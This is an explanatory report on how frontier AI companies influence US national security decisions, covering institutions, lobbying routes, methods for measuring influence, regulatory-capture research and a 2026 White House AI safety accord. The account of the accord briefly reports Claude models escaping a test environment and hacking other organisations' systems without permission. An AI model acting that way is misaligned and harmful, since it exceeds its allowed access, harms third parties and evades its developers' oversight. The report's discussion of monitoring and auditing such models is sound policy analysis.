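# How AI companies influence national security strategy: elected leaders, officials, advisers and contracts

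## Who decides national security strategy, and where a company can reach them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Armies and intelligence agencies buy their models to sort intelligence, write software and find weaknesses in computer networks, and governments also worry about what others could do with the same models. The companies try to influence government decisions about defence, intelligence, exports of sensitive technology and the military use of AI. "National security strategy" here means all of those decisions, whether or not they appear in a document with that title.

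A company can take a request directly to an elected leader or work through an intermediary, such as an official, an adviser, a lobbyist or a contracting office. Which route is worth the effort depends on who makes the decision, and in the United States several institutions each decide part of national security strategy.

### The president and the departments

The president commands the armed forces, directs the intelligence agencies and signs the directives that bind both. The National Security Council, created by a 1947 law, advises him. President Donald Trump reorganised it on the day he returned to office. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) lists its members, among them the vice-president, the attorney general and the secretaries of state, treasury, defence and energy, and describes the levels of committees below them. At the lowest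 level, council staff chair working groups of officials, mostly assistant secretaries, who draft the options. A committee of deputies checks that the options are ready for decision. Cabinet-level principals then try to agree. They can settle many matters without the president, but questions they cannot agree on go to the full council. The national security adviser chairs the principals, sets their agenda and chooses who attends.

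Formally, then, much of a decision takes shape among people few voters could name, but practice has changed. In May 2025 Trump put more than 100 of the council's staff on leave. Former staff members read this as a sign that he trusted the State Department more, according to Mitchell (2025), in *Inside Trump’s Shake-Up of the National Security Council*. Marco Rubio is now both secretary of state and national security adviser. In October 2026 Trump added a separate task force for AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump calls it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, a much shorter chain of command than the council's.

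The Defense Department is the largest customer. The administration calls it the Department of War, which is formally a secondary name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The department has a yearly budget of about $1 trillion and decides which systems to buy, how to test them and how much autonomy a weapon may have. Emil Michael, an undersecretary and former Uber executive, runs its AI work. The intelligence agencies, some of which are part of the Defense Department, choose for themselves which models to use and on what data.

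The Commerce Department is responsible for export controls, and it issues or refuses licences for sensitive goods such as advanced AI chips. The commerce secretary is not a listed member of the National Security Council, although the national security adviser can invite any senior official to attend. The department's formal power to license does not guarantee that it makes the decisions. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes the recent loosening of controls on AI chips to Trump himself.

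### Congress

Congress acts on defence mainly through two yearly bills. The defence authorization act sets policy and authorizes programmes, and the appropriations act supplies the money. Lawmakers can change what the president requests. For 2027 the administration asked for $400 million in regular funding for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, and hoped to get most of the rest through a separate budget package. Senate appropriators wrote in $9.4 billion instead, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

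Each bill passes through committees in both chambers and then a negotiation over the final text, so negotiators can drop a clause late in the process. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that in November 2026 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that a "right to repair", which would let the services fix more of their own equipment, would survive, even though both chambers had put a version of it in their bills. The final negotiation may therefore matter more than the committee stage to a company that wants to block a provision.

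Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI by October 2026, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Much of American AI policy therefore rests on presidential directives, voluntary promises and contracts, all of which a president can change faster than a statute. Control of Congress will also change in January, after Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections.

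### Four forms of one decision

The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers, so whether an agency may use a commercial AI model to sift Americans' personal data is a practical question. A published strategy, a binding rule, a budget line and a contract term could each settle it, but they differ in who writes them and whom they bind.

A published strategy sets direction. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, for example, calls for faster collection and analysis of intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Such a strategy pushes officials to use the model, but they have to look elsewhere to find out whether a particular search is allowed.

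In June 2026 Trump signed a binding directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It forbids the agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". What counts as unlawful depends on existing law, so if that law allows an agency to buy location data and search it, the directive does too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, dismissed the directive's assurances about rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The directive also gives nobody a right to sue, and part of it is classified. It is easier to undo than a statute, because a later president can replace it, just as Trump used it to replace his predecessor's memorandum.

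Congress can use the budget to stop a practice. If the appropriations act barred spending on AI searches of Americans' data, agencies would have to stop those searches, even if the strategy called for them. Funding can also make a practice easier. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which would give agencies more computing power of their own for any work the rules permit.

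A contract term binds only the buyer and the seller, but it can be the strictest of the four. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its condition would have ruled out such surveillance even where the law permits it. In May 2026, eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, accepted "lawful operational use" on classified networks, a term that prohibits only what the law already prohibits.

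The forms also affect one another, so a supplier that wins a limit in one negotiation can lose it to a rule that someone else writes. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or degrade a system the armed forces depend on. It also requires them to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the directive's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

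### What the companies want

The most obvious thing AI companies want is sales. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google contracts to develop military uses of their models. This market is still small compared with that of the traditional arms makers. Toh and Ayoub put the 2025 defence revenue of Palantir, a data-analysis firm that has long sold to the military, at $903 million, against $76 billion for Lockheed Martin. But the companies expect growth, and all of them would benefit from a rule that speeds up buying. NSPM-11 orders agencies to revise their procurement so that they can adopt the newest models quickly and from more than one vendor.

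Many in the industry also want few restrictions. In August 2025 a group of investors and companies set up Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who would slow AI down. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backs it, and Meta has announced its own fund.

Government can also protect American AI companies from rivals, especially Chinese ones. American developers complain of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers and so gets much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mainly Chinese entities of doing this on an industrial scale and promised to share information with the American firms. In June, NSPM-11 ordered that partnerships be built against distillation. Both steps suit the companies as well as a government that wants to stay ahead of China,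 and neither document shows who asked for them.

The remaining wishes sound odd coming from a seller. Anthropic wanted limits on what its customer could do with the product. Several companies have also asked for safety rules, or suggested they would welcome them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both warned about the pace of development in 2026 and supported a slowdown. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, replied that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His criticism is fair, but it leaves out an ordinary commercial reason to want a rule. A firm that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors unless a rule holds them back too.

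The AI industry has no single position. On surveillance, Anthropic turned down terms that its competitors signed. It has also argued for tight controls on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which designs the chips, has pressed for looser ones. Even inside OpenAI, one founder pays to defeat politicians who would slow AI, while another has called for slowing it. Judging whether the industry got its way therefore usually requires asking which company wanted what, and when.

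### Six routes

A company's wish can reach a decision by six routes:

1. The president, through meetings, calls, gifts and personal agreements. In late September 2026 Trump received AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord on reviewing their own work.
2. Congress, meaning members, their staff and the committees that write the defence bills. More than three dozen industry associations asked the defence committees in November to drop a limit on share buybacks by defence firms, as Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported.
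3. Officials, both political appointees and career staff, in the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department.
4. Advisory bodies, which recommend but do not decide. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is one.
5. Go-betweens outside government: lobbyists, trade associations, policy institutes and former officials. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, until earlier that year secretary of the Army, to advise its leaders and deal with government among others, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026).
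6. Contracts, which put a supplier's staff in regular contact with the customer and give the supplier a say over terms of use.

Contact with the president or members of Congress is direct, and everyone else on the list is an intermediary. Most of the officials who matter work for the president and keep their jobs at his pleasure, so a company that wins one over benefits only as long as the president agrees or does not much care. An official may be the real decision-maker on issues the president does not care about, but is closer to a messenger on those he does. For example, as national cyber director, Sean Cairncross helped lead the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In November 2026 the White House replaced him, with Trump's support, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

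People also move between the routes. Sacks came from venture capital, became the president's adviser on AI, and stepped down in 2026 to co-chair the science advisory council. Michael runs AI at the Pentagon and sits on Clayton's task force.

A company can make the same request through several channels. At its first official meeting, in October 2026, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the science council, and it said it would talk to the companies that build frontier models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. A developer with a view on biological risks could give it to both the task force and the council, and the task force might then read it again in the council's report. The White House may also be involved when contractors deal with Congress. Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House, and work with it, when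 Congress asks them about their work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

Anthropic's dealings with the government in 2026 show how loosely these routes are connected. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds, and Anthropic sued. In April Amodei met senior officials at the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that Anthropic and five other companies met members of the task force on December 3 to set dates for the accord's safety controls.

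## How to tell influence from access and agreement

Anthropic and the other companies had access at the December 3 meeting with the AI task force, meaning that people with a say in a decision heard them. Their access does not show whether the meeting changed any date or standard. "Influence" here means a difference between the decision a government made and the one it would have made without the company's effort. Nobody can observe that second decision, so every claim of influence depends partly on an estimate of what it would have been.

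Access is often mistaken for influence because it leaves a record in visitor logs, lobbying disclosures and photographs. Mistaking agreement for influence is a subtler error. A president who already wants the armed forces to buy AI faster will sign an order that pleases every AI supplier, even if none of them had contacted the White House. A supplier's lobbyists, who want credit from their employer, and its critics, who want someone to blame, then both have a reason to attribute the order to the supplier's influence.

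### Five questions

Anyone who wants to check a claim of influence can ask five questions:

1. What did the company ask for before the decision?
2. Who received the request?
3. Did the decision change afterwards?
4. Who else wanted the same thing?
5. What would probably have happened anyway?

To test whether a company influenced a decision, we need a specific request, with a date showing that it came before the decision. A call for "American leadership in AI" fits almost any outcome, and praise for a decision that has already been announced shows only that the company likes it. It also has to be one company's request, because AI firms often disagree.

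The recipient's job shows which route a company's request took and whether it could have worked. An official who handles export licences, for example, can do little about a clause in a Pentagon contract. A company often sends the same request to several people, and then only the timing or a document that passed between them can show which one advanced it.

To identify a change, one needs something earlier to compare against, such as a previous draft, an existing rule or a budget request. Funding for the Golden Dome missile shield is an easy case because anyone can compare the Senate's figure with the administration's request. But one cannot tell from the two figures who caused the change.

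The search for others who wanted the same outcome should cover officials, rival firms, members of Congress and the military, as well as the company's open allies. The last question takes the most judgement. Useful evidence includes what the decision-maker said before the company made contact, and what the same government decided in similar cases where no company tried to influence the outcome.

The public record on the campaign against distillation is thin, but it makes company influence plausible. The developers' complaint matches the order in NSPM-11, and the companies may well have alerted the government, since a developer is well placed to notice suspicious traffic on its own service. But nothing public shows who received a request, the White House's science director had taken up the issue two months earlier, and the administration had its own motive in the rivalry with China. Proving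 influence would require finding the request and the person who acted on it.

### An invented example: 20 requests

Suppose a company sends the Pentagon 20 requests while officials are drafting a directive on military AI, and the final directive grants 12 of them. The company's lobbyists could truthfully report a 60 per cent success rate.

Someone then checks the dates and finds that the government had announced seven of the 12 measures before the company wrote its list. Officials in the department had been seeking three more for their own reasons, which leaves two that the company may have influenced.

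| Step | Requests |
|---|---|
| On the company's list | 20 |
| Granted in the directive | 12 |
| Granted, but already announced | 7 |
| Granted, not announced, but also sought by officials | 3 |
| Candidates for influence | 2 at most |

The two requests are only candidates because the fifth question is still open. Suppose one was for a shorter security review, which another agency had introduced a year earlier. The Pentagon might well have copied that agency without being asked. Suppose the other was for permission for the supplier's engineers to work at military sites. An early draft forbade this, the company objected in writing to the official in charge of the draft, and the next version allowed it. Nobody else seems to have asked for the change, so this request is better evidence of influence than the other 11 together.

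The subtraction can also remove requests where the company did have influence. Governments sometimes drop plans they have announced, and the company may have saved one of the seven when the budget office wanted to cut it. Officials who had been losing an argument for years may have won it because a supplier backed them. Putting such a request back on the list requires evidence that the plan was in danger or that the officials had been losing.

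Some influence never gets onto the list. If the company talked officials out of a strict testing rule before anyone wrote it down, the directive won't show it. A count also treats all requests as equal, although one of the two requests that survived could be worth more to the company than everything else it asked for.

### Four methods and how they go wrong

The 60 per cent in the example is a measure of preference attainment, the share of a company's stated wishes that a decision fulfils. The measure is quick to use, works on many decisions at once and allows comparisons between companies. Its typical error is to credit a company with results that came from other people's work or from luck. A lobbyist can also raise the score by asking mainly for things that were already expected to happen. Low scores can mislead too, since a company that asks for 50 things in order to get one may be satisfied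 with 2 per cent.

Process tracing follows one decision step by step through drafts, emails, calendars and testimony to find out what shaped it. A company's request can't have influenced a draft that was final before the request arrived, but an earlier arrival shows only that influence was possible. A note in which an official explains that he changed a clause because the company objected is nearly conclusive. Investigators rarely find such a note, and in national security it may be classified. Without one, they depend on the memories of participants, who tend to exaggerate their own role, and they can easily construct a neat explanation to fit an outcome they already know.

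A researcher can also compare a company's submission with the final text, looking for shared wording or proposals, as studies of companies' public comments on AI policy do. This works best when a phrase is so unusual that two people are unlikely to have written it independently. Common phrases are weak evidence, because the company and the government may both have taken them from an existing law or from each other's earlier papers. The method also rarely detects deletions. If the final defence bill drops the "right to repair", contractors who opposed it get what they wanted even if none of their wording appears in the bill.

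The comparison of opponents looks at two companies that wanted opposite things from the same decision, as Anthropic and Nvidia did over chip exports to China. Both companies faced the same president in the same month, with the same news, which rules out many explanations for why one of them won. But the comparison doesn't show that the winner's tactics worked. The winner may have had a friend in the White House, but it may also have asked for what the president already wanted, or won because it was the larger company.

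The methods work better together. Researchers can use preference attainment to find decisions that deserve a closer look, then use process tracing to test a few of them thoroughly for influence.

### Business leaders and foreign policy, 1974 to 2002

Political scientists have also tried to measure influence across a whole field of policy. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Jacobs and Page (2005) criticised earlier research for usually examining only one possible influence at a time, such as public opinion or organised business. To test these influences against one another, they used eight pairs of surveys from 1974 to 2002 that asked the public and a group of leaders about foreign policy. The 2,916 leaders surveyed included government policymakers, business leaders, labour leaders and experts.

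Their tool was regression, a statistical method that estimates how far each of several factors goes along with an outcome when the others stay the same. In simplified form, the model looks like this:

policymakers' support = a + b₁ × business + b₂ × experts + b₃ × labour + b₄ × public + error

Each b is the number of percentage points by which policymakers' support rises when support in that group is one point higher and support in the other groups is the same. If b₁ were, hypothetically, 0.4, then 10 points more support among business leaders would go with 4 points more among policymakers. Holding the other groups' support constant addresses the fourth question, who else wanted the same thing. Jacobs and Page also ran versions with a time lag, which relate policymakers' views to the other groups' earlier views. This helps address the possibility that officials had persuaded the business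 leaders rather than the reverse.

Internationally oriented business leaders showed the strongest and most consistent effect, followed by experts. Labour had a smaller but still significant effect, and the general public had considerably less, except under particular conditions. The pattern generally held across military, economic and diplomatic questions, and held in several versions of the model. It varied somewhat between the House, the Senate and the executive branch.

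This evidence supports the view that business carries weight in foreign policy, but it does not show that a given company can change a given decision. Jacobs and Page use policymakers' stated preferences as a proxy for policy, and the two can differ. A senator may tell an interviewer that defence spending is too high and still vote for the aircraft built in his state. A survey of opinions on broad questions also does not cover the wording of a contract or the terms of an export licence, where an AI company's interests often lie. And a sample of business leaders cannot isolate the influence of a single supplier with a product to sell to the Pentagon.

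Jacobs and Page point out another problem, which is that business may influence the experts. If companies convince experts who then convince officials, the model attributes that effect to the experts because it holds their views constant, and b₁ contains only what business achieves without them. The model would then understate the total influence of business where business works through experts. It could also overstate that influence if a war or a rival's new weapon changes the minds of executives and officials at the same time, since the two groups would then agree without either having persuaded the other.

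It is also hard to separate the influence of groups that mostly agree, because only the cases where they disagree can show whose view counted. A much-cited later study by Page and Martin Gilens concluded that economic elites had a strong effect on American policy and average citizens almost none. Bashir (2015) showed that their test tends to underestimate the effect of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. In the same data, when average Americans and elites disagreed, each group got the policy it wanted about equally often. This criticism doesn't overturn the 2005 result, which used a different dataset, but it is a reason not to treat a small coefficient for the public as proof that officials ignore public opinion.

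Officials may also be wrong about what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Some of the gap between policymakers and voters could therefore come from this error rather than from business pressure.

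### Regulatory capture and an early map of the routes

Critics who think an industry has too much influence often call this regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define the term as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad rules that officials thought up on their own and good rules that a company pushed through.

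To show capture, one therefore has to answer all five questions and defend a view of the public interest. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance in their dispute, that would have been influence by almost any standard. Whether it was also capture would depend on whether one thinks such surveillance protects the public or threatens it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, no other goal came up in more than seven, and security came up in only one.

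The older theory of capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, describes established firms that welcome strict rules because the rules keep out new competitors. Later scholars widened it to include rules that are too weak. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors.

In the interviews, held in January and February 2024, the researchers read out definitions, showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10, control of information in nine, and the social or technical standing of industry figures and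 influence over the media in seven each.

Several examples of agenda-setting directly concern national security. Companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China. One researcher said that attention to text and image generation let military, police and surveillance uses go unnoticed. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to move an argument into technical detail, where they know more than anyone else in the room, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

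This is useful for identifying the routes of influence, and the researchers are careful about what it can show. They contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which avoided the companies' own publicity but also excluded the people who know what the companies asked for and which efforts failed. The only two interviewees from government were a current and a former congressional staffer, and no interviewee was listed as working in defence or intelligence. The table of channels may also have prompted people to name things they would not otherwise have thought of. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, although many disliked how much influence it had.

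Wei and colleagues also define direct and indirect influence differently. They count contact with any policymaker, including agency staff, as direct, and treat academics, think tanks and the media as intermediaries. This puts elected leaders and Pentagon officials in the same group, so the study's figures cannot show which of the two a company would do better to approach.

Agenda-setting is also the channel for which the five questions work worst. If a company spends years telling Washington that AI is a race with China, there may be no dated request and no single recipient, and officials may sincerely believe it themselves by the time they make the decision. A researcher looking for other people who wanted the same thing would then find those officials and rule out the company's influence. The remedy is to look earlier, at when officials began to describe the problem in those terms and whom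 they had been listening to. The answer will usually be less certain than for a contract clause.

### What a count of mentions can measure

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The researchers built the list from earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts. They then tested and refined it on 100 news articles about AI regulation, in which they found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

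The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a collection that experts had put together, and took another 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in about ten of the articles from the experts' collection (40 per cent) and about two of those from Reuters (3 per cent). Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24 per cent of the first set and 5 per cent of the second. The gap in lobbying reflects how the articles were chosen, not how much companies lobbied. The experts had picked articles that interested people who study capture, while a news agency reports events and seldom covers quiet conversations with officials.

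Deciding what an article describes is also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. In one case, an article presented a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up, as a way for Mistral to get closer to the German government. Only one reader classed this as economic coercion of a government. The team then limited that label to explicit threats and removed it from the article. Birhane and colleagues settled their disagreements by discussion and removed labels on which they could not agree, so the final numbers do not show how much the readers first disagreed. They describe the work as an interpretation and say that it does not measure how much capture takes place.

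Some of their mechanisms do not involve influencing a government decision. The most frequent specific mechanism was disregard for existing laws, at 17 per cent, followed by misinterpretation of laws, at 14 per cent. A company that ignores a privacy law may do serious harm and get away with it, but it has not necessarily persuaded anyone in government to decide anything.

Neither study's totals can therefore show which channels matter most. In the interviews, a mention means that an expert thought a channel important, and in the articles it means that a reporter described something that two readers put under the same heading. Neither count measures how often the channel worked or how large the decision was. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that the biggest channel by far was the impression that the whole industry agrees, which trade associations help to create. The totals count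 that opinion once, the same as a passing remark about dinners. In defence, news coverage is also biased towards public disputes. A quarrel over a contract produces dozens of articles, but much of the business happens where reporters can't see it and goes unreported, such as when a supplier gets a clause changed in a classified annex.

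## The president: meetings, gifts and personal agreements

Meetings between a president and company chief executives get plenty of coverage because both sides usually want people to know about them. The coverage shows who attended and when, but seldom what anyone asked for.

### What meetings, gifts and orders leave on record

On September 4, 2025, Trump and his wife gave a dinner for technology executives. The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) gives the date, a photograph and the theme, which was how AI could put the United States in front, but it reveals little about whether any guest raised export controls or testing rules. Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025) reported that the guests took turns praising Trump while their industry was pressing for a hands-off approach to AI, and that many of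 them had given to his inauguration fund earlier that year.

Private meetings leave little public record. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he had met Trump that day and discussed export controls on Nvidia's chips. The public knows what they discussed because Huang chose to mention it.

Gifts are easier to trace than conversations. An inaugural committee has to report donations of $200 or more. In October 2025 the White House named donors to the ballroom Trump is building, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, but did not publish how much each gave. These records don't show whether a donor asked for anything. Neither side has any reason to write a request down, and there may not have been one, since a donor may simply want goodwill for later. When most large companies give, the gifts also can't explain why one of them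 got its way and another did not.

A signed text is better evidence because it has a date and fixed wording, but readers can still mistake its cause. On September 29, 2026, the day the heads of the AI companies came to lunch, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The order also gave them 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Trump had been insisting on the term himself, and no company is known to have asked for it, so someone who saw only the guest list and the order might credit the guests without good reason.

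Orders that a president decides not to sign are the hardest to study, because no signed document shows what the objectors achieved. In May 2026 Trump postponed an AI order after technology billionaires objected, according to Fortune (2026). The order would have set up a voluntary procedure for new models. Politico reported that one objection was that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. If the reporting is right, the objectors achieved more than most companies do through a signed document.

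### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026, has left a fuller trail. It followed an embarrassing run of disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounted. The text takes up one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

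1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning how far its behaviour matches what the developer intended. They apply during training and after release, and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
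3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of everyone above and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The text says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Banks and listed companies have worked with a similar arrangement for years, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* pointed out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the same analysis notes that it has no legal force or penalties and that no agency supervises it. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company may read the result. A developer can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report to itself.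 The companies had already taken or promised some of the measures, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The six signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Huang. Many more people came to the lunch. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir among those who did not sign. Palantir and AMD are not known for training frontier models, so the lack of their signatures means little. Amazon and Microsoft do train their own models, so it is harder to explain why they did not sign.

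### Who wrote the accord

According to the best available account, Zuckerberg shaped the pledge with help from others. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. They sat next to each other and discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then discussed with Huang which principles the companies could take to their next meeting with Trump, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang helped to win over the other guests.

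This account relies entirely on anonymous sources. But Politico spoke to five people familiar with the meeting and also concluded that Zuckerberg was the chief architect of the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg's allies, like lobbyists, would have a motive to exaggerate his part, but two of the five sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text before the lunch.

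The officials' contribution matters for judging influence, but it is the least clear part of the account. They may have corrected a few words or removed a role for a government agency. The sentence about later laws could have come from them, from Anthropic or from Zuckerberg's first draft. A copy of that draft would answer most of these questions.

*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from other chief executives' calls for a slowdown. The accord gave the industry a way to respond to the hacking incidents without slowing any company down. It is a reasonable guess that Zuckerberg meant it as an alternative to a slowdown.

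### The task force and its deadlines

After the lunch, Trump said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the accord. That gave the companies a chance to comment on the choice of their own overseer, but no public record shows what they said. On October 4 he announced the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. His vice-chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist.

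The task force's members include the vice-president, the defence secretary, the treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Nobody on the published list works for a frontier AI company. The companies talk to the task force but have no seat on it, so they can't vote on its recommendations.

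The charter gives the task force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Gold counted that period from the charter's adoption in mid-October, so the report should be due around the middle of February 2027. The task force can extend its work, or an agency can take it over. It is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, examine existing statutes and consider what Congress might do. It is also to avoid burdens that hinder competition, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. Officials told the Journal that the task force would leave risk management mainly to industry. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said. This is a very favorable starting point for companies that want to avoid binding rules, but the public record does not show that any company asked for it, and Trump already held the same view.

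On December 3 the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates, which the September page had lacked. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
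| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The promises are still voluntary. A company can meet the first auditing deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and it only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting. But a journalist can check in January whether Meta has an auditor, which nobody could have done with the September text. The dates probably came more from the officials than from the companies, since the six firms could have put deadlines in the page they signed if they had wanted them.

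These meetings can also help the administration. According to CNA, the companies and the task force used the same meeting to repeat the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies that made the discoveries were therefore backing the administration's message as it dealt with an alarming story.

### What the same access did not win

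In September Amodei called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced models. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea, but Trump dismissed the fear that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China lead, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). On the morning of the lunch he went further and promised that the government would not limit AI development or support "guardrails". He vowed never to "stifle" a technology that he expects to become bigger than the industrial revolution, the Associated Press reported.

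Amodei then sat down to lunch and signed the accord. He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he considered the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and the description did not commit anyone to a next step.

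Amodei proposed his own next step in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier companies, put evaluators inside them and let the government block dangerous training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He did not want a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

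The charge fits the older theory of capture, in which strict rules shut out newcomers. It has some basis, because a company of Anthropic's size can pay for audits and absorb a 90-day delay more easily than a start-up that has just caught up with it. But the burden would fall first on the leading developers, including Anthropic. Capture also requires an actual policy outcome, and the government has not adopted Amodei's plan, so the charge is at most a prediction about the law's effects.

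If weak rules also count as capture, the accord is a stronger candidate, because a company wrote the text and the president adopted it. Calling it capture would still require showing that the public would be better off with stricter rules and that the accord hindered them, and there is little evidence that it did.

### Testing both outcomes

| Question | The accord | A slowdown or binding rules |
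|---|---|---|
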